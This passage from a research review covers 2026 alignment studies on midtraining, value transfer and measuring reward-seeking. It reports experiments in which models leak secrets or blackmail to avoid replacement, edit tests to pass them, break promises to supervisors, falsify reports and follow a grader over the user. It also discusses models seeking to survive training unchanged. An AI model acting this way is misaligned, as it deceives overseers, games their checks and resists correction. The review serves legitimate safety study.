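If models rely on resemblance to the documents, it should matter whether the documents contain worked examples. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading runs. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that favours qualified crews that have had the least work and never mentions cost. Another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. In the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, both policies led to the same choice of crew.

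With 190 million tokens of documents, the main result was similar to the cheese result. When the two policies conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90 percent of the time after training on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time after training on the other documents.

A second experiment tested whether the models followed rules withheld from the fine-tuning examples. The documents covered all seven clauses of the charter, but the fine-tuning examples required only five. The table shows how often the models followed the other two.

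| Model | Unrelated documents | Charter documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

Some of the charter documents showed dispatchers applying the two clauses. When Baines and colleagues replaced these with the same amount of plain description, the improvement shrank in both models, so part of what looked like generalization from a described rule came from examples in the documents. In a similar experiment with an invented programming language, models followed the rules that had not been demonstrated less often after fine-tuning than before.

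A few examples can also outweigh the documents. The researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples, or 2 percent, to favour the opposite policy. The charter model's rate of following the charter fell from 90 to 13 percent, and the other model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92 to 46 percent. Baines and colleagues treat this as a sign that midtraining is fragile. Learning from the changed examples is also reasonable, because the other 98 percent give no information about which policy is right. The CoinRun agents learned from a similarly small share of informative levels. This is a risk in real fine-tuning, where the data may contain a few examples that favour the wrong value and nobody may notice them.

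Asking the model would not have revealed the change, because in ordinary conversation the charter model trained with the 164 altered examples described and endorsed the charter about as readily as the one trained without them.

### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tested their method on a safety problem. A model working as a company's email agent discovers from the messages that another system may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company secrets. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning conversation had one question and one answer.

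The baseline was fine-tuning on conversations that included the assistant's written reasoning, without any documents. These are the rates of harmful action:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Baseline: conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents made a large difference for Qwen2.5-32B. For Qwen3-32B, the baseline had already removed most of the harmful actions.

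The test is long and involves tools, and the model has to discover the temptation itself, so the test is very unlike the fine-tuning conversations. It is much closer to the documents, which discuss self-preservation directly. So the model could be following whichever theme in its training is closest to the test, as the assistant that refused to be shut down may have done.

Li and colleagues tested whether more conversations could replace the documents by keeping the documents at 41 million tokens and varying the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Adding documents helped at every number of conversations. With them, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many conversations to reach the same result. Qwen3-32B needed about a sixtieth as many without written reasoning and about a tenth as many with it.

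At the largest training set sizes, however, Qwen3-32B did about as well with reasoning conversations alone. That would be expected if documents help mainly by resolving ambiguity in a small set of examples. But both rates were close to zero, so the test could no longer detect a difference. Each point also came from a single training run.

### Rules and reasons

A model that understands why a rule exists might apply it to a case the rule doesn't explicitly cover. To test this, Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the values and reasons behind them, and the third added many detailed subrules. The second and third were equally long, and the researchers used the same amount of training data for all three.

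Both additions reduced harmful actions. This doesn't separate composition from lookup, because reasons give a model something to derive new behaviour from, while subrules give it more cases to match. Reasons had an advantage on one particular fault, in which models reinterpreted their safety rules to justify harm:

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
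| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found stronger evidence against matching by situation. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts that closely resembled their tests, in which an AI has a chance to reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The assistant behaved well in every transcript, but the model's rate of misconduct on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When they generated the responses with instructions that led the assistant to reason more about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Both sets showed good behavior in the same kind of situation, so a model that copied the action from the nearest situation should have done about equally well with either.

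They then trained on conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Although these were less like the test, 3 million tokens of them worked as well as about 85 million tokens of transcripts modelled on it.

Much of this result depended on the quality of the answers. In the last step of preparing the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document that describes Claude's intended values. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent. The model may have learned principles from the better answers, or it may have learned a habit of discussing ethics at length whenever a dilemma appears, which would also reduce misconduct in these tests.

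### Why OpenAI found little effect

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using training text that included about 1 percent documents in which an AI behaves well under temptation. On multiple-choice questions about such situations, the rate at which the models chose the bad action fell from 45 to 9 percent. The researchers had written an average of about 2,800 documents for each question, so the documents' resemblance to the questions could explain much of the improvement. But the rate also fell from 40 to 6 percent on questions from a textbook, for which they had written no documents.

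OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a test of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither set. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

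On the multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the earlier study. On more realistic conversations, the two copies given documents usually scored about the same, and neither did worse than the third. On one benchmark, the copy whose documents showed badly behaved AIs did better than the copy whose documents showed well-behaved ones. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more salient to the model.

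A follow-up at Google DeepMind used a method closer to model spec midtraining. The team listed good traits for Gemini 3 Flash, then generated documents about a world in which Gemini has them and conversations in which it shows them. The four tests were unlike this training. In one, the model played a therapist while a simulated client tried to get it to endorse delusions. In another, an auditing model tried for five turns to get it to violate a trait. The conversations improved the results on all four tests. The documents improved the results on most of them, often adding to the gain from the conversations.

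| Study | Content of the documents | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | An assistant's values and the reasons for them | Conversations that show the same values |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini's good traits | Conversations that show the same traits |
| OpenAI | Fictional AIs that choose well or badly | Mathematics, coding and question answering |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories about admirable AIs | General chat, then in some runs reinforcement learning for harmlessness |

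OpenAI did not train its model on conversations that showed the values in its documents. The closest comparison in Li and colleagues' work is training on documents without matching conversations. This also did far worse than training on both, so the results agree to that extent.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the last row. Training on documents and stories reduced Claude's rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, even though only general chat data followed them. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. The content also differed. Claude's documents described the model's own character, and many of the stories explained an AI's reasons for its choices. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

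The kind of later training probably matters. When Baines and colleagues replaced supervised examples with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task, without written reasoning, the charter documents' advantage over unrelated ones shrank from 34 to 8 percentage points. Models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. Similarly, in the Google DeepMind team's early attempts, models could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

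The Gemini team also produced an ambiguous training set by accident. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request is unclear, the team generated examples of it doing so. After training, the model asked for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?" Every example was reasonable, but the set fitted both "always ask" and "ask when the request is unclear". Mixing in ordinary conversations helped with problems of this kind.

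### Training one value and moving others

Even examples chosen to teach a single value can change several. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects for 66 values from Claude's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and respecting a user's chosen approach. They fine-tuned separate copies of four models on one value at a time, using two methods. The first used 4,000 pairs of answers per value, with one answer in each pair fitting the value better. Existing collections had enough pairs for 49 of the values. The second method used 5,000 generated conversations per value.

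They tested the models on 11,188 scenarios, each of which sets two values against each other. A language model judged how far each response followed a given value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If training on value A changes a model's average score on value B, the transfer score is

- (after − before) / (1 − before), if the score rises or stays the same
- (after − before) / before, if it falls

Suppose training on A raises the score on B from 0.6 to 0.8. This closes half of the gap between 0.6 and a perfect score of 1, so the transfer score is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 would lose half of the starting score, giving a transfer score of −0.5.

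Each combination of model and method gives a matrix of 49 trained values by 66 tested values, or 3,234 scores. For Qwen3-8B with answer pairs, the average score for the targeted value was 0.33. For the other values, the average size of the change, up or down, was 0.18, more than half as large as the intended effect.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these scores before training. One method used a text embedding to compare written descriptions of the values. Another had the model give answers that support a value and answers that oppose it, then subtracted the average internal activity for the opposing answers from the average for the supporting ones. The difference is a direction in the model's activity, and the method predicts that two values with similar directions will shift together.

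| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with the transfer scores |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions | 0.05 |
| Internal activity, best methods | 0.45 |
| Highest possible for a symmetric measure | 0.89 |

The limit is below 1 because A is as similar to B as B is to A, while training on A may affect B more than training on B affects A. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank, so most of the transfer remains unpredicted. The result for descriptions is more troubling for tests of learned goals, because researchers choose their lists of values by what the words mean, and those meanings barely predict which values will change together.

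### Whether linked values are separate units

Values that shift together in training can still be separate units. Brown and Young's method for predicting the preferences of maze agents assigned a number to each colour and shape and used a table of how training on one feature changes the others. The matrix of transfer scores could serve as a similar table. If training on honesty always lowered discretion by a known amount, a designer could add examples of discretion to compensate. But if two values rose and fell together under every kind of training, no experiment of this kind could tell them apart. A test that counted their combination as new would then be counting one unit as two.

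The transfer scores can make values look linked when they are not. Every scenario sets values against each other, so a value's score may rise because the competing values have weakened. For example, training a model to avoid padding might make it give less weight to caveats. Its score for giving clear answers would then rise in scenarios where clarity competes with caveats, even if it gave clarity no more weight than before.

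The links also depend on the training data. The transfer matrices had correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 between different models trained by the same method, but only 0.58 to 0.69 between the two methods, even for the same model. Liu and colleagues take the overall similarity as a sign that models share a structure of values. However, models trained by the same method also had the same examples, which could account for some of the agreement. Each pair of answers counted towards one value in training but could be relevant to several, so a model trained on "honesty" may have been learning a second value from the same pairs.

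Evidence from models' internal activity is also mixed. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, averaged the internal activity of 23 models over typical examples of opposed moral categories. The averages for care and harm pointed in broadly similar directions in 18 models, and the averages for respecting and subverting authority did in 21. Preference training made models better at judging moral cases but hardly changed how they grouped the cases internally. The overlap may partly reflect subject matter, since obeying and defying a teacher both involve teachers, so it doesn't mean that the models confuse the opposed categories.

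Training a model on several values at once gives more direct evidence. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then tested whether each model kept to its values after the researchers inserted an earlier answer that violated them. Models kept to their values better when the directions for the six values were more similar, with a correlation of 0.43. Similar values may have reinforced one another, or they may have acted as one value with six times as many examples. If the second explanation is right, the model learned fewer distinct values than the researchers listed.

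Honesty and discretion could change together because the original training examples taught both or because the model links them. To find out which, researchers could retrain on answer pairs relevant to only one of the two values. If honesty and discretion stopped changing together, the original examples had taught both. If they still changed together, a model's success on the missed fracture case would be weaker evidence that it had combined two separate values.

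## Changing what a model believes is rewarded

Researchers can also leave a model's values alone and change a belief that should combine with them. If a model wants to please someone and learns that this person's tastes have changed, it should behave differently without further training. A stored habit should stay the same, because it never depended on anyone's tastes.

This idea is useful for studying reinforcement learning, where a grader, usually a program or another model, scores each output. A model might learn to do what its designers intended, or to do whatever the grader rewards. Both goals produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the designers intended.

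*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 notices this, ignores the user's request and answers 4.

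A model can also exploit its rewards without reasoning about the grader. It might learn to mark difficult software tests as "skip" so that they can't fail. A model with only this habit would keep skipping tests even after learning that the grader now counts skipped tests as failures, while a reward-seeker would stop.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest test would state the grader's preference in the prompt, but models often treat this as a trap. GPT-5.5, for example, once took a conflict between grader and user to be a test and wrote the code the user would prefer. Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated articles, memos and textbooks that present a chosen claim as true. These documents describe only what other parties want, unlike the documents about a model's own intended values. They never show a model acting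 on those preferences, because the trained model could then imitate that behavior.

Changing a model's belief about what its grader rewards is not enough to show whether it is trying to please the grader, because its other beliefs may change too. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a shorter expression called a comprehension. If a model learns that its grader rewards comprehensions and starts to write them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues call this inference belief transfer, and it ruined their early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents in which European law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support European law, and wrote comprehensions.

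They solved this by making the grader disagree with someone else. One copy of the model reads that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, while the other copy reads the reverse. Each copy trains on about 20 million tokens of documents, half for each party. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, defines the result as

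grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party doesn't − rate of f when the other party wants f and the grader doesn't

Here f is any behaviour that researchers can count, such as writing comprehensions. In the most striking experiment, f was breaking a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its coding task. One copy had read that the grader rewards finished tasks at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had read the opposite. Four simple kinds of model would behave as follows:

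| What the model learned | Grader wants finished tasks, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants finished tasks | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of finishing tasks | breaks promise | breaks promise | 0 |
| A habit of keeping promises | keeps promise | keeps promise | 0 |
| To do what the leadership wants | keeps promise | breaks promise | −100 points |
| To please the grader | breaks promise | keeps promise | +100 points |

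### How often o3 broke its promise

Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. These are the rates at which an early and a late version broke the promise, each based on about 300 attempts:

| Version of o3 | Grader wants finished tasks | Grader wants honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
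| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version behaved much more like a model whose goal is to please its grader. When it believed the grader wanted honesty, it usually kept its promise, even though it had also read that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. So a low rate of broken promises in an ordinary test might only mean the model expects the grader to reward honesty.

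A difference in percentage points can mislead when a rate is close to 0 or 100%, because the rate has little room to change. Højmark and colleagues therefore compare log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), for most of their results. The conclusion about promises is the same on this scale. Changing the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one.

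Log-odds also make it easier to see what the gap measures. Suppose a model has a habit h of breaking promises, the grader's wishes shift its log-odds by g, and the leadership's wishes shift them by d. The two copies then have log-odds of

- h + g − d, if the grader wants the task finished
- h − g + d, if the leadership does

The difference is 2(g − d). The habit cancels, as it should, but so does anything the grader and the leadership have in common. A gap of zero could mean that neither influences the model or that both influence it strongly. For the promises, g − d is about 0.4 in the early version and 2.1 in the late one.

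In a second test of honesty, where the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

### The control authorities

To test whether the late version simply responds more strongly to anything it reads, Højmark and colleagues used four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The law, a fictional "Digital Code Clarity Act", was a control because a coding model had little reason to care about it. They measured three neutral points of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors or stops when one occurs. They trained 36 copies of each of four versions of o3, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three points of style and two directions.

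The gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training for all three pairs that included the grader. It changed comparatively little for the other three pairs. If the model had become more obedient to documents in general, those gaps would have widened too, unless the increase applied equally to both parties in every pair.

The increase was clear on short Python problems and on the task with the promise. But on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma, and on ordinary agentic programming exercises, some gaps with the grader grew while others were uncertain or shrank slightly. The researchers don't know why. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given kind of situation, so a model could be a reward-seeker when it writes code but not when it chats.

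### Models with known goals

Nobody knows what o3 was trying to do, so Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose goals they had chosen. They fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. For example, the model trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions.

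On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader over them. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, and that training had shifted it towards users. They also found that this model had learned its goal less thoroughly than the other two models. Both explanations are reasonable, but they came after the result. They also mean that the sign of a gap is less reliable than a change in the gap.

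A better check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit their rewards. These models earned rewards for code that passed a set of tests, and learned to edit the tests. The table shows the average gap between the grader and the other three parties for comprehensions on short Python problems.

| Model | Original | Trained to exploit rewards |
|---|---|---|
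| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain why these models began to write more comprehensions for the grader. The models had apparently learned something broader. Redwood Research had also noticed that the gpt-oss model took up reward-seeking faster than the Kimi model and reasoned about it more openly, which fits the difference in their gaps.

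### Combining a goal with a belief, or matching documents

The coding results are some of the better evidence that a model can combine a goal with a belief. The fine-tuning data had no examples of the model choosing comprehensions for a grader, so the model had to connect a new fact about the grader with a tendency it already had.

Lookup is a rival explanation. A coding problem with automatic tests looks more like a document about code graders than like the transcript of a company meeting, so a model might recall the documents about the grader and follow whatever they recommend, regardless of who recommends it. In one transcript, the late version of o3 recalled that the grader favored single quotation marks, did not recall that the leadership wanted double ones, and used single ones. Reinforcement learning on code could strengthen this kind of recall and so widen the gap.

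The three models with known goals count against this explanation because they followed different parties despite having the same documents and Python problems. Resemblance between the problems and the documents can't account for that difference, although it could still contribute to the gap in any one model. In one transcript, the late version also recalled both sides' wishes about honesty and chose the grader's, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers picked the transcript as an illustration. The researchers could test the explanation more directly by comparing the early and late versions only on attempts that mention both preferences.

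The promise experiment is more worrying than the one on coding style but is weaker evidence of composition. Its documents describe situations in which a rule blocks a task, and specify whether an agent is rewarded for secretly breaking the rule or for admitting failure. These situations are close to the test, so the model had less to work out.

### Side effects of the documents

Documents can change more than the intended belief. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model think of it more often. If such an effect is equally strong in both copies, it changes h in the formula above and cancels out. It does not cancel if the documents make one party more vivid or believable than the other. The researchers matched the documents for length,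 number and tone, but they can't rule out such differences. These differences are a weaker explanation for the growth of the gap, because every version of o3 read the same documents.

Setting the grader against users also doesn't completely remove belief transfer. A model could read that users prefer loops, doubt it, reason that a grader probably knows what good code looks like, and write comprehensions for the users' sake. This seems less likely for promises, where the documents say the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure.

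A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before they got reliable results, and models that could recite the new facts when asked often failed to use them in a task. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) attempted a replication by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have affected its behaviour enough to show it. The o3 result comes from a single training run, so it is not strong evidence that all such training has this effect.

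### Approval for its own sake

A model might seek the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The grader gap doesn't distinguish the two, because both kinds of model do what the grader rewards as long as a grader is present and the model believes the documents. They would differ once the grader no longer had any power over the model, since a model that sought approval only as a means would have no reason to keep seeking it and could pursue its other goal instead.

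Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that focusing only on reward misses similar motivations that are at least as plausible. For example, a model might want to produce whatever behaviour training will reinforce, so that it survives training in its present form. Such a model would usually follow the grader too, so its gap could look like that of a model that simply likes high scores.

Reward-seeking may also be unusually hard to train away. The CoinRun agents stopped running past the coin when a small share of training levels had it elsewhere, because those levels rewarded reaching the coin. To correct a reward-seeker the same way, designers would need training tasks in which pleasing the grader earns less reward than the intended behaviour. But the grader gives out the reward, so a model that correctly predicts the grader always earns at least as much as one that behaves as intended.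 More training may only make the model better at predicting the grader.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes gene frequencies, gives one way to analyse how training makes a trait more common. In a simple case, each training step makes every kind of output more or less common in proportion to its reward. The equation then becomes

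change in the trait's frequency = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 30 of 100 attempts. These attempts earn an average reward of 0.8 and the others earn 0.5, so the overall average is 0.59. The covariance between reasoning about the grader and reward is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.59 = 0.063. Dividing by the average reward of 0.59 gives 0.107, so the frequency of this reasoning rises from 30 to about 41 percent.

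A trait can spread without causing the higher reward. If long attempts succeed more often and also happen to contain more reasoning about graders, both length and reasoning about graders will increase. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to track traits that training selects even though the reward doesn't target them.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked the framework in experiments with several reinforcement learning set-ups.

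One such pressure may be the variety of the training. *Physics of RL*, a separate and earlier toy model, leads to the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this could happen. Assume that:

- Each environment has its own narrow habit that earns reward there and nowhere else.
- Pleasing the grader works in every environment, and practice in one environment carries over fully to the others.
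- At the start, the model is 100 times less likely to use the general strategy than the habit.
- For every 100 training steps in which a strategy can be practised, its log-weight (the logarithm of its relative probability) rises by 1 for a habit and by 0.8 for the general strategy, which works slightly less well.

The model trains for 1,000 steps in total. The general strategy gains 8 however many environments there are, but the model practices each habit only during its own environment's share of those steps.

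| Environments | Gain for each habit | Gain for the general strategy | Final odds of the general strategy against the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | about 1 to 740 |
| 10 | 1 | 8 | about 11 to 1 |

The better habit wins when there is one environment, but when there are ten, no habit is practiced enough to keep its lead. If nothing carried over between environments, the general strategy would gain only 0.8 in each of the ten, and the final odds would be about 1 to 120.

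The toy model in *Physics of RL* is similar. Puria (2026) explains in *Puria's Shortform* that, in its framework, rewarding a behaviour highly makes the model more skilled at it and strengthens the motivation behind it at the expense of other motivations. Both effects spread more to similar kinds of task. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very unlikely. The boundary where this happens is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

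Variety also helped small transformers learn to combine phrases, but it doesn't favor pleasing the grader over doing what users want if both earn the same reward. Both are general strategies, so they would gain from variety in the same way. The grader's mistakes do favor pleasing the grader, because each one rewards a model for following the grader instead of the user. Redwood Research's models had graders that accepted edited tests, and they came to side with the grader much more strongly. The o3 experiments can't show how much variety contributed, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run and didn't vary the number of environments.
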